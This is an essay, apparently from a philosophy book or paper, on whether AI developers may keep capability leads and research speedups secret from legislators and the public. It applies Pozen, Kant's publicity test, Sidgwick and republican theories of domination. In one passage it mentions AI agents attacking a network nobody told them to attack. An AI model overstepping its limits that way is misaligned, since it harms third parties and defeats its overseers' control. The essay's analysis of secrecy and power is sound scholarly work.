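| Confirmed speedup | Anthropic thinks it may have passed its own threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
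| Announced model | Anthropic has an unreleased model that is stronger than its public ones | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Announced model | That model can sway voters better than any campaign (invented) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The unsuspected speedup gets the highest possible score, but if someone describes it as "using AI in research", it isn't a secret, because everyone knows that AI companies do that.

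Anthropic's speedup scores 2 because anyone can read about it, but readers cannot check the evidence, and METR published its findings about a year after the faster pace began. The second description refers to the roughly 12 weeks when Anthropic had told METR, but not the public, that it might already have passed its threshold. Few people knew, though METR, an independent organisation, was among them. The public found out late, but not hopelessly late, and they already knew that there was a speedup and could have guessed that it was near the threshold.

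The announced model also scores 2. People know that it exists and one remarkable thing it can do, but not how much stronger it is in general. They heard about it after the company had begun using it but before any release. Suppose, for illustration, that the same model was extraordinarily good at political persuasion and the company kept this secret. The secret would be almost as deep as the unsuspected speedup. The proof would help outsiders only a little, by telling them that there was a powerful model they could ask about.

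A developer that wants to look open will prefer the broadest description, and a critic will prefer a narrow one. For questions of legitimacy, the most useful description is just specific enough to change what outsiders do. No legislature would change its plans on learning that an AI company uses AI, but it might well do so on learning that the company's research had tripled in pace, so the unsuspected speedup should score 8.

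### Do citizens have a claim on a company's secrets?

Anthropic says its redactions are meant to keep information from rival developers. If so, they keep it from the public only as a side effect. Governments also keep secrets like this, and Pozen argues that American citizens have a claim to know about a policy aimed at a single foreign leader because the government gets its authority from them, acts in their name and spends their taxes.

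None of those reasons applies to a company, which acts in its own name with its investors' money and was not elected. Pozen's constitutional argument does not apply either, since a company is not a branch of government. He also rejects the idea that a government owns its information as a private citizen might, partly because intellectual property exists to encourage competition and creative work. That purpose is a reason to let a company keep its secrets.

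Scheppele's version looks more promising, because she wrote about private parties and her reasons do not depend on citizenship. But Marx, in a review with the same title as her book, *Legal Secrets*, points out that she considers only disputes between parties who come before a judge. Customers and investors have dealings with an AI developer that could lead to such disputes, but most citizens do not. Her rule that people need protection from secrets that could ruin them might be extended to everyone a company's power could ruin, though she did not argue for this herself.

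Her theory has a rival from law and economics, which Saks describes. It holds that courts protect information that people spent money or effort to acquire, because otherwise nobody would bother to acquire it. Under this theory, a company can own a trade secret but not its knowledge that it pollutes, since it did not invest in finding that out. The methods behind a research speedup are like a trade secret, because they are expensive to develop and valuable to rivals. The fact that research is going three times as fast is closer to a by-product, like the knowledge of pollution, and a developer would hardly stop trying to speed up its research because it had to report the result.

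The public's claim on a company's secrets therefore has to come from the complaint about power or the complaint about ignorance, not from the depth of the secrets. Where such a claim exists, depth makes the wrong worse by preventing people from pressing the claim. A legislature that doesn't know about a company's capability is no better placed than one that doesn't know about a CIA programme.

### Do deep secrets last?

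Secrecy may be less worrying if secrets leak anyway. In *The Implausibility of Secrecy*, Fenster (2014) argues that the American government has much less control over its information than its critics and defenders assume. Large bureaucracies have to share information to work, and it gets out through leaks, mistakes and public sources. Many deep secrets eventually come out despite extraordinary protection.

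Pozen suggests that deep secrets may be especially prone to leak. An official who dislikes a shallow secret can argue about it with many colleagues, and to some extent in public, without giving it away. An official who dislikes a deep secret may have nobody to turn to except a reporter. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, seems to have been in this position when he called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme. Employees of AI companies leak too, and some have spoken to Axios about unreleased models.

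But the surveillance programme began in 2002, and the newspaper did not publish its story until 2005, a year after learning of the programme. Fenster himself says that efforts to protect deep secrets can delay disclosure even when they cannot prevent it. For some secrets, delay is enough, because a developer with a hidden research speedup can pull further ahead every month.

We can study only the deep secrets that have come out, so nobody knows how many remain hidden. Pozen makes this point about presidents, and it applies equally to companies.

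Fenster makes claims only about the American government, and his explanation may fit an AI developer less well because it depends on information passing through many people in a sprawling organisation. A research team that uses AI in place of most of its staff needs to share information with fewer people and has fewer employees who might leak it.

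## Kant's publicity test applied to an AI developer

Whether a company's secret is wrongful depends on the reasons for keeping it, not only on how deep the secret is. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test that applies to the plan behind a secret in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states could stop going to war. The test appears in the second appendix, on whether politics can agree with morality. Under the test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, stating what they do and for what purpose.

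Kant starts from the idea that justice is something people could proclaim in public. If a plan can succeed only in secret because everybody who heard of it would resist, Kant thinks such universal and predictable resistance can come only from the injustice with which the plan threatens everybody. One of his examples is a state that makes promises to other states but intends to break them whenever its own welfare is at stake. If it announced this policy, the others would avoid it or unite against it, so the policy can work only in secret and is unjust by Kant's test.

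### What the test covers

The test is hypothetical, so a person only has to imagine announcing an action and work out what would happen. An action can therefore pass even if the person keeps it secret, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that Kant never suggests ruling out all secret actions.

The test also applies to maxims rather than single acts, so the same silence can pass or fail depending on its purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic told METR, but not the public, that its research speedup might already have passed the company's own threshold. If Anthropic left this out of the public report to avoid helping rivals, it acted on a maxim that many companies state openly. It could hardly have said that it was trying to keep regulators quiet, though there is no evidence that this was its purpose. Outsiders can see what a company does much more easily than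 why, so a developer can apply the test to itself more easily than outsiders can.

Kant adds that the test is "only negative". A maxim that fails is unjust, but one that passes may still be unjust. In this respect the test is weaker than his categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats satisfying that rule as enough to make an action permissible.

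The test covers only actions that affect other people's rights. Hiding a model that could change who governs a country plainly could affect those rights, but keeping a soft-drink recipe secret hardly does.

### Two readings of "incompatible"

A maxim might fail Kant's publicity test because announcing it would defeat its purpose (the self-defeat reading) or because a rational public would reject it (the rational-public reading). Kant's general argument suggests the second reading, since it refers to necessary and universal opposition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his examples all depend on self-defeat.

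In Kant's example of rebellion, a rational public might well disagree with the results of his publicity test for both the rebels and the ruler. Kant asks whether a people may overthrow a tyrant, and grants that the tyrant would have no cause to complain. But if the people wrote into their constitution that they would use force against the ruler in certain cases, they would be claiming power over him. He would then not be the head of state, and they would have failed to found the state they wanted. Because they would have to hide their intention to rebel, Kant concludes that rebellion is unjust. But the ruler can openly announce that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt, because he is strong enough for the announcement to do him no harm.

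### Four maxims for a developer

The table applies both readings to four maxims a frontier developer might act on. The wording is invented, but real companies give reasons much like those in the first two rows.

| The developer's maxim | Would announcing it defeat its purpose? | Would a rational public reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| We keep our training methods from rivals so that they cannot copy them. | No | Probably not |
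| We withhold details that would help attackers so that nobody uses them to do harm. | No | No |
| We understate our research speedup so that legislators do not act before our lead is secure. | Yes | Yes |
| We announce our lead and use it as we please, because nobody can stop us. | No | Yes |

A developer can say publicly that it keeps its methods secret from rivals without revealing those methods, and the rivals will have assumed it anyway. A rational public would probably accept this secrecy because it encourages research, and even the rivals want the same protection. The public might still want somebody to inspect inherently dangerous methods.

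Withholding details from attackers is easier still to defend, because the secrecy protects the public. Attackers who hear the policy learn only that such details exist. But the maxim covers only details that would help them. If a developer's model can break into power grids, publishing the technique is dangerous, but disclosing that the model has this ability may not be. A developer that hid both would need another reason for hiding the ability.

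The maxim about legislators fails on both readings. If legislators heard it, they would stop trusting the company's figures and probably act at once, which is what the company wanted to prevent. A rational public would reject it because the decision whether to regulate belongs to the legislature, and the company would be taking that decision away by controlling what legislators believe. The maxim would also fail if the company kept silent about its speedup for the same purpose instead of understating it.

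### The developer that has nothing to hide

The hardest case for Kant's publicity test is a developer that announces a lead nobody can challenge. Kant himself warns against concluding that a maxim is just because its holder can publish it, since "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims". The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass the test.

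Kant's example of a large state that wants to annex a small one has the same weakness. Kant says the large state could not announce its plan, because the small states would form an alliance or other powers would fight over the territory. But if the large state knows that nobody will intervene, it can announce the plan and carry it out, and this doesn't make the annexation any fairer. On the self-defeat reading, then, whether a maxim passes the test depends partly on how much power its holder has.

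Kant's test is awkward to apply to AI because a developer's power may grow quickly. While its lead is small, the developer would have to hide any plan to escape control, because a government could still stop it. Once the lead is large enough, the developer could publish the plan. For example, it could understate its research speedup all year, secure its lead in December and then tell the public everything. Its power would then pass the test, even though the deception it used to gain that power would fail.

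The rational-public reading avoids this result, because being unable to resist a plan is not the same as agreeing to it. But it is harder to apply than a test of whether legislators would react to an announcement, which is often fairly easy to predict. Deciding what rational people would accept requires a view about what companies may do with their power, which is the question in dispute. Kant promised a criterion that anyone could apply easily, and this reading doesn't provide one.

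Kant thought openness shows that a powerful party is acting rightly only if a common law already binds that party and the others. Between states, this meant a federation to prevent war. He even held that a neighbour who lives outside any common law wrongs me without attacking me, because I have no security against him. An AI developer is not in that neighbour's position, because it is subject to the laws of its country. But if its lead became so great that no government could enforce those laws against it, people could not judge from its openness whether it was acting rightly.

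At the end of the appendix, Kant adds the positive principle that maxims which need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. This principle does separate two developers that both announce their lead. One wants to give legislators time to prepare, so its plan cannot work unless they hear about the lead. The other makes the announcement because nobody can stop the company, and its plan can survive publicity but doesn't need it.

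Threats are a problem for this principle because they need publicity too. A developer might announce its lead so that everybody gives in without a fight, and this would work only if people heard the announcement. Kant could reply that he meant plans that succeed by removing people's mistrust, and threats do not do this. It is hard to know whether he meant that, because he put off explaining the principle to another occasion.

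### Why a surprise raid can be just

The self-defeat reading also condemns fair plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan to raid the local mafia on a particular day. If they announced the date, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but nobody would call the raid unjust for that reason.

The obvious repair is to state the maxim more generally. Any government can publish the rule "Police may search suspects' premises without warning if a judge agrees". But almost any policy can pass the test if it is described generally enough. The encyclopedia's example is courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept their decisions more readily. Announcing this would defeat the policy, but announcing that officials may pursue one legitimate goal while letting people think they are pursuing another would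 not. Similarly, a developer that misleads legislators could describe itself as "choosing the timing of announcements with care". Pozen met a similar problem in measuring how deep a secret is, and in both cases there is no agreed rule about how specific the description should be.

Part of the answer may be that a maxim includes the agent's purpose. The police can leave the date out of their maxim and still describe what they are trying to do, but a developer that leaves out "so that legislators do not act" has omitted its purpose and described a different maxim from the one it acts on. This rules out the crudest evasions but doesn't settle every case, because purposes can also be broad or narrow.

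The encyclopedia reports a better answer from the American philosopher David Luban, who suggests that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if whatever would frustrate the plan rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The raid therefore passes, since mafiosi who hide from it are trying to escape a lawful arrest. The maxim about legislators still fails, because legislators who respond to news of a research speedup are doing their job. The test also gives roughly the right result for trade secrets. Publishing a training method would defeat the purpose of hiding it, but only because rivals would profit from copying it, not because the developer had wronged them.

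Luban's suggestion brings the two readings closer together, because anyone applying the test must then judge whether people would be right to resist, as well as predict whether they would.

### Sidgwick's defence of secret morality

A developer might reply that legislators would not be right to resist. Perhaps legislators would panic and shut down a careful company, leaving the field to a reckless one. In that case, the developer could argue, everyone would be better off if the careful company understated its speedup for a while.

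The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick provided the philosophical defence of this sort of secrecy. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick argued that an action can therefore be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong if done openly. Kant, by contrast, treats the need for secrecy as a sign that an action is wrong.

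He explains this by comparing celibacy with lying, both of which would be disastrous if everybody practised them. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because most people will want to marry anyway. But if it announced that lying is sometimes permissible, people would become less reluctant to lie, and lying would spread. Justified lies therefore have to stay rare, and their justification fairly quiet. Sidgwick goes further and concludes that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

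Sidgwick's argument is about an ordinary public, which might misunderstand a complicated rule or stretch its exceptions. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, he thought, a lie could be justified only if anyone in the same position would also be justified in telling it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects to this claim in *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*. If everybody knows that others will keep a promise only when the utilitarian calculation favours it, nobody can predict what anyone will do, so even the enlightened might do better with some secrecy.

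Luban calls Sidgwick's position "conspiratorial utilitarianism". The elite acts on a doctrine the public doesn't know and, worse, hides the fact that it has suppressed the doctrine. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), Luban contrasts this tradition of noble lies, which goes back to Plato, with the Enlightenment belief that ordinary citizens can think about politics without a guardian. He describes that belief as an article of faith, so appealing to it is unlikely to persuade a developer that has lost faith in its legislators.

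Sidgwick can be answered without such faith. His defence works only if the person keeping the secret is right about the consequences. A developer that predicts legislators will respond foolishly has a conflict of interest, because it stands to gain money and power if they do nothing. And if its prediction is wrong, nobody else knows enough to correct it. Understatement also does harm that a utilitarian would have to count, because once one company has done it, legislators have reason to doubt the figures of every developer, including honest ones.

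Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the idea that moral rules must be suitable for people to teach, acknowledge openly and use to justify themselves to others. Hooker was replying to the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who had criticized his moral theory on this point.

### A public rule for keeping secrets

Sidgwick may be right that some secrecy is necessary, but the reasons for it need not be secret too. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Gutmann's co-author Dennis Thompson examined secrecy in democratic governments, where officials cannot ask citizens to approve a particular secret without revealing it. Pozen reports that Thompson compared this difficulty to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Citizens can still approve a general rule about secrecy, which Thompson called "second order publicity about first order secrecy" (quoted in *The People's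 Right to Know and State Secrecy*, 2018).

That article also develops his claim that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness. When a legislature passes a law giving people access to government files, it must decide which files the law covers, and therefore which ones the government may withhold. If citizens have the authority to decide through their representatives what the government must disclose, they also have the authority to decide what it may keep secret.

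A public rule can allow officials to hide even the existence of a secret. In the United States, an agency that receives a request for a record may refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Agencies can use it when a plain refusal would reveal that the record exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a general rule allowing such responses could pass Kant's test, as long as the public can debate the permitted grounds and there are procedures to check how officials use them. This differs from Sidgwick's position because the government does not hide that it sometimes acts on secret grounds.

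A similar rule might let developers refuse to say whether an internal model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. They would have to refuse even when the answer was no, since otherwise each refusal would amount to a yes. Someone outside the company would also have to set the permitted grounds for refusing, because a company that writes its own rule and decides alone when it applies has published a policy without anyone else's approval.

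One way to test the four maxims is to ask whether a legislature could openly pass a law permitting each of them. We can easily imagine laws that let companies protect their methods and keep dangerous details from attackers, and perhaps one that lets a developer wait a short time before reporting a research speedup. A law that let developers mislead the legislature until it was too late to act would be absurd. The legislature could also forbid a developer to do as it pleases with its lead, but the ban would be of little use if the developer had become too powerful to be forced to obey.

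### Where a public rule is not enough

The public may know a rule but not how officials interpret it. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) gives the example of American surveillance before Edward Snowden's leaks. Anyone could read that the law let the government collect records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation, but a court whose rulings were mostly classified had decided that this could in principle mean all records. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions raises the same worry, because people who know the reason still know little about how the company applies it.

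Some rules also stop working once people know them, as Thompson accepted. Prosecutors may have a policy of not charging protesters for minor disturbances, but announcing it might encourage more disturbances. This is a harder case than the police raid, because the policy itself has to stay secret, not just the details of one operation. Bruno would allow the secrecy if prosecutors are open about completed cases, so that the public can judge whether they have been fair.

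That solution depends on people being able to change the policy after they find out. Voters who dislike how prosecutors treated last year's protesters can demand a different policy next year. If a developer reveals its research speedup only after securing a lead that nobody can reverse, the public can still judge the secrecy but can no longer do anything about it.

Luban gives a practical reason not to leave the test entirely hypothetical. Officials are more likely to adopt policies that could survive publicity if they expect those policies to be made public. A developer that applies Kant's test in private, expecting nobody to check the answer, will find it easy to pass.

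### Does the test bind a private company?

Kant's test covers all actions that affect other people's rights, so it can apply to a private company even though he called it a formula of public right and applied it to rulers, peoples and states. The rebels in his example hold no public office either, and they come under the test because of what they plan to do to the state.

Still, there are good reasons not to apply the test to everybody. It assumes that people who learn of a plan will resist it because it is unjust, but sometimes they resist because the planner is unpopular. Open-records laws, which let citizens inspect what officials have done, fit Kant's idea reasonably well, but publishing the names of a cause's donors or a private association's members fits it less well. A shopkeeper who supports a hated minority may hide her support so that her neighbours do not boycott her shop. Announcing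 it would defeat her purpose, but the neighbours would be at fault. She would pass Luban's version of the test, though that would not protect her if the law made her reveal her name.

Bruno bases the duty to disclose on power and influence, not simply on whether someone holds public office. He would let small donors stay anonymous, because they are more vulnerable to threats, but would make large ones disclose what they spend. He would also let ordinary citizens, but not paid lobbyists, petition legislators privately. His reason is that a democracy can tolerate unequal influence only if people know about it and can argue over whether to allow it. He thinks private bodies also owe the public an explanation when they restrict basic liberties. His examples include companies that run prisons, employers who threaten workers for organising, and technology firms that collect personal data.

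Bruno doesn't discuss AI developers or rely on Kant, but his argument helps show which side a frontier developer is on. Like a donor, a developer spends private money and never asked voters for authority. It may also have enemies, and a government might punish it for its founders' politics, so it has some claim to the protection a donor needs. Its employees' donations and memberships deserve the same privacy as anyone else's.

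When it hides its capability lead, however, the developer is much more like an official. The donor hides from people who would punish her for something she has every right to do, and her secret gives her hardly any power over them. A developer that hides a decisive lead from legislators is avoiding the people whose job is to decide what the law should allow, and the longer it succeeds, the less they can do about it. This matters even if the developer isn't a government. It can fairly complain of copying by rivals and theft by attackers, but it can guard against both under maxims it could make public.

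## Domination by a company that never uses its secret lead

Kant's test applies to plans, so it is little use against a developer that doesn't plan to use its lead against anyone. People might still object to being at the company's mercy. The fullest account of that objection comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought unrelated to the American party. Modern republicans understand political liberty as independence from arbitrary power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The best known of them is Philip Pettit, who set out the theory in *Republicanism* (1997) and revised it in *On the People's Terms* (2012).

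### The kind master

The standard republican example is a slave whose kind master lets him live as he likes. If freedom means non-interference, the slave is free as long as nobody restricts his choices or is likely to. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree, because he does everything with the master's permission and the master could withdraw it at any time. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit said that for the Romans, having a boss made people unfree.

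For republicans, freedom is the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. According to Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, freedom is a matter of degree, and people are free to choose whether to do something to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with their choice.

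The word "uncontrolled" is needed because some interference does not harm freedom. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If he asks for the key tonight and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms. If she kept the key because she herself had decided that he drank too much, she would dominate him, even if she meant well.

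In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts force as interference, along with attaching a penalty to an option, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. He objects to a power to interfere with people's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs, but is not much worried by a power to interfere in trivial ways.

### Nine months with a dangerous model

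Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, tests it on copies of government software, and finds that it could break into most of the government's networks. For nine months the developer uses the model only for its own research and tells nobody outside the company. The directors have no wish to attack anyone, and they don't. In October they announce the model and help the government repair its networks.

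If freedom is non-interference, nobody seems to lose any when a company never uses its secret lead. On the republican view, people lose freedom if the company could have interfered with their choices at will and they had no control over it.

Government networks contain the records that officials use to pay pensions, issue passports and register voters. Anyone able to alter those records has the capacity to interfere in a person's life, for example by stopping her pension or removing her from the electoral roll, and anyone able to read them could find material for blackmail. Companies, like individuals, can dominate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, but Lovett and Pettit count corporations as agents because a corporation's hierarchy lets it form judgements and pursue purposes over time.

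The company's power over the state also makes this a question of legitimacy. Pettit treats domination of some citizens by others as a matter of social justice and reserves legitimacy for relations between citizens and their state, so a company that could dominate only its customers would raise a question of social justice. But republicans think a state's power is rightful only if its citizens control it, and their control is worth less if a company can secretly change what the state does. This is true whether or not the company is itself a kind of government.

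It is harder to say whether the company could interfere at will. One objection is that a capability isn't power until somebody uses it, and a model used only for research is no more a weapon than a chemistry department is. Pettit would ask whether an existing agent can interfere as things stand, which is domination, or whether some agent might acquire the means to interfere, which is only a danger to worry about in proportion to its likelihood.

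Simpson quotes Pettit's requirement that a dominating capacity be "more or less ready to be exercised". Directors who could launch an attack by typing an instruction already have such a capacity, but if the model would need another year of training first, they have only the prospect of it. Many real cases would fall somewhere between, because an attacker might have to map the networks, rent servers and persuade a dozen engineers to help. Pettit's wording is vague about these cases, which is roughly where it should be vague. The engineers matter because they can refuse, and a company whose AI can do their work has fewer people to persuade.

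To dominate anyone, the company must also know that it has the means to interfere. Pettit argues that people who don't know this are, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. This has the odd result that a developer could avoid dominating anybody by never testing its models. Pettit can reply that an untested model still creates a risk of domination, and that the risk is high if the company is likely to find out what the model can do. Even so, a director who suspects what it can do, and could confirm it with an afternoon of testing, seems to have most of the power already.

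Domination depends on someone's will, so it does not cover every danger from an internal model. When AI agents attack a network that nobody told them to attack, as they did in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the company may be negligent, but the victims are not dependent on its permission.

### Is anybody controlling the company?

The directors' decency is not a form of control, just as the master's kindness is not. Nor is a company rule against hacking, if the company can rewrite it. On Simpson's account of Pettit's view, a check must either come from outside the powerful person or be disabling in the way a phobia is. A model's trained refusal to hack does not disable the directors in this way, because the company can retrain the model. The refusal restrains them only for as long as they want it to.

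Criminal law is a better candidate. Anyone with a brick can break a neighbour's window, but neighbours do not dominate one another, because the law protects them well enough. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being present, whether or not she knows about them.

Hacking is a crime too, but a law restrains people only if somebody could enforce it against them. Police who have never heard of the model would not look for signs of it. If a pension office lost its records in June, they might blame a foreign government or a careless clerk. The company could break the law with little fear of punishment, so it dominated nearly everyone in the country for those nine months. If the police could trace any breach to the company within a day, the law would restrain it and the secrecy would matter much less.

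### Unfree without knowing it

Domination is usually obvious to everyone involved. Slaves know who their masters are, and the masters know that the slaves know, which is why slaves flatter and placate them. Because the company in the thought experiment keeps its lead secret, its model gives people no reason to flatter the company.

For Pettit, this doesn't affect whether people are free. Someone who learns that another person had power over her last year will realise she was less free than she thought. Citizens who heard the company's announcement in October could say the same about the previous nine months.

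Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much protection people need. They have enough if they can look others in the eye and the others' power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. Suppose that a minister meets one of the directors in June and speaks to her as an equal. He feels no fear, but he fails the test because she could read his private files that evening, which gives him good reason to fear her.

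Secrecy does spare people the influence a company gains when others know how powerful it is. If the company had announced the model in January, ministers might have started deferring to it at once, and it might have got its way on taxes or regulation without attacking anything. Pettit cites Hobbes's remark that a reputation for power is itself power. A company that wants to keep its model secret gives up that influence, because it cannot make a threat without revealing what it has. But it can still interfere covertly, which secrecy makes easier.

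If the company lied, it would be interfering with the minister's choice, not just holding the power to interfere. Suppose the minister is deciding whether to replace an old network and asks whether any developer has such a model, and the director says no. Pettit lists misrepresenting someone's options as a form of interference. Saying nothing to someone who never asked is harder to classify that way.

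Republicans do not need to blame the company for having the power. Pettit warns against turning every complaint about domination into an accusation. Often the complaint should go to the state, which could have passed better laws. Lovett and Pettit add that many people may share responsibility, as northerners did when they helped to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act. A legislature that protects company secrets without asking what they might include bears some responsibility too. But the company's secrecy prevents the legislature from dealing with this particular power, and that gives citizens a complaint against the company itself.

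### Does only the risk matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a version of freedom as non-interference, think republicans mistake the risk of losing freedom for its loss. As Moen explains, they hold that people are unfree to do something only if someone else prevents them from doing it, not merely because someone could.

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, applies this strictly. If a neighbour opens a gate to his garden but credibly threatens to kill anyone who goes through it, people are still free to go through, but not to go through and then walk home. A supporter of Carter's view can therefore say that the threat reduces their overall freedom. Awareness is irrelevant here too. If the Australian government fences off the outback, a resident of Milan becomes unfree to enter it even if she never meant to go. The developer's secrecy would therefore be no excuse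 if it had shut people out of something.

But the company hasn't used its lead, so the remaining concern is the chance that it will. As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer accept that when a master hasn't interfered with a slave, interference is a matter of probability. If, to use an invented figure, there were a 1% chance each month that somebody in charge would turn the model against a government network, the chance over nine months would be 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6%, which is quite high for something so serious. If the directors were so reliable that the chance was practically zero, there would be very little to complain about.

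Republicans agree that the probability matters. Pettit says that people have more to worry about as a powerful person becomes more likely to turn hostile, but that they also have reason to object to the power itself, and this reason stays the same however unlikely an attack is. If only the risk matters, the company could answer the complaint privately by appointing steadier directors and limiting access to the model. Republicans would reply that people would still be subject to the company's power, just as a slave with a kinder master is still a slave.

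Reasonable people will probably continue to disagree about whether a perfectly trustworthy company would wrong anyone by having such a model. The disagreement may not matter much, because outsiders cannot know that the company is trustworthy. Since they don't know about the model, they can neither estimate nor reduce the risk it poses, and the company has a conflict of interest in estimating it. People who agree with Carter and Kramer therefore also have good reason to want outside control, to keep the risk low. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) himself allows that the two theories might reach equivalent judgements about freedom, perhaps because the things they identify tend to occur together.

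### If any crowd could dominate you

Simpson argues, more radically, that republican freedom is impossible because some group could always overpower any given person. If he is right, saying that a developer dominates people tells us little, since any group that could overpower them, such as the customers in a nearby café, dominates them too.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to control the slave alone, but any two could do it together. If one is hostile and the others are kind, the slave depends on the kind ones not to join the hostile one. If all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to stay in their favor. Simpson compares him to a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. If all the villagers have sincerely given up their caste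 prejudices, only their convictions prevent an attack, and republicans say that other people's good convictions are not enough to make anyone free.

Republicans cannot simply deny that unorganised groups have power, because they rely on such a group themselves. They say that a state does not dominate its citizens if the people could rise up and resist it. Simpson argues that if the people have that power before they organise, they also have the power to crush any individual.

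Lovett and Pettit reply that people can act together only under certain conditions. They imagine a woman who runs through a park every evening, and two neighbours who would each like to attack her but could do it only together. The neighbours cannot do it unless each knows that the other is willing and they share some idea of where and when to meet. They might later meet these conditions, but for now they do not dominate her. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the segregated American South dominated a black customer even if they never said a word, because everyone there knew that if one of them told the black customer to leave, the rest would back that person up.

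This reply seems right to me about strangers in a park, but less convincing about three masters who see each other every day. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might have good reason to fear the masters.

 The developer needs no such coordination. It is already organised, its directors can give orders, and it knows how an attack would work.

Citizens who wanted to restrain the company, on the other hand, would have to meet the conditions Lovett and Pettit describe. They would need to want the same thing, know that others wanted it too, and have some idea of what to do. During the nine months nobody knows there is anything to resist, so the secret protects the company's power by keeping its opponents from forming a group.

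Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. Even if that is true, it matters how many people's virtue it depends on. A café customer is safe unless several strangers turn on her at once, but the whole country relies on the virtue of a handful of the company's directors.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that domination explains what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object mainly to being another person's inferior, which he calls subordination. As Pettit reads him, subordination exists only if the people involved register the difference in power, for example when the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party responds with fear or gratitude. Kolodny also thinks that individuals can be inferior only to other individuals, so a company cannot subordinate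 anyone, although its directors could.

On this account, the company seems to do nothing wrong during the nine months. Nobody outside it feels fear or gratitude, and the directors neither use their power over the public nor show it off. Pettit objects that this makes the problem too easy to solve. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, Torvald could solve it with enough goodwill, and the law could stay as it was. A developer could likewise solve its problem by behaving well, without giving up or disclosing any of its power.

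Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, though he finds inferiority more so. He also thinks that an equal opportunity for "informed, autonomous influence" over political decisions can keep officials from being citizens' superiors. A legislature that debated network security in June would lack information that the directors had. That supports the complaint about ignorance, which applies even if nobody feels inferior. But Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary.

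He also objects that republicans find domination everywhere, because almost anyone could interfere with anyone else. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi answers with Dorothea Gädeke's view that a power to interfere is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality. The developer's power would probably qualify. This model is dangerous only until the government repairs its networks, but the company's money, computing power and legal right to keep secrets will help it build the next one.

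### Rules that everyone knows

In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Frank Lovett, Pettit's co-author, departs from the usual republican view. He considers power arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules, known to everyone concerned, constrain its use from outside. Pettit, by contrast, wants the people subject to a power to share control of it.

By Lovett's standard, a confidential safety policy does not help, because the people it is meant to protect don't know about it. Publishing the policy is not enough if the company can change it whenever it likes. The law against hacking is widely known and comes from outside the company, but it is not effective while the company can break it undetected. An inspector could make the law effective if they had the power to examine records of how the company used the model and to stop an attack.

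On Lovett's account, everyone has to know about the rule, but not necessarily about the model. A legislature could require any company with a model capable of breaching government networks to admit an inspector, without the public ever learning which companies had one. The account therefore leaves more room for secrecy than it first appears to.

Suppose that a well-known and strictly enforced law let the company read the private files of one religious minority and nobody else. The company's power would not be very arbitrary in Lovett's sense, although he could condemn the law as unjust for other reasons. Pettit could object that the minority had no proper share in controlling the power used against it. Pettit's stricter requirement seems better for a company that might influence the government itself, because otherwise the company could help write the rules that kept its power from counting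 as arbitrary.

### Republican arguments about AI companies

Recent work that applies these ideas to AI mostly concerns systems that companies use on the public, not models they keep to themselves. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that algorithms and the companies behind them can interfere with what people do and think, while those people have no comparable power over them. It accepts that even unused power can make people unfree. One remedy it proposes is to give users more control over the algorithms they deal with, which customers often want anyway. An internal model has no users outside the company, so neither user controls nor customer pressure would help.

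In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) discusses automated systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The model in the thought experiment does none of this to the public. But *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) makes a broader claim. It argues that new relations of power, as well as particular decisions, must generally meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. The company fails this last requirement from January onwards, because nobody outside it can assess a relation they have never heard of.

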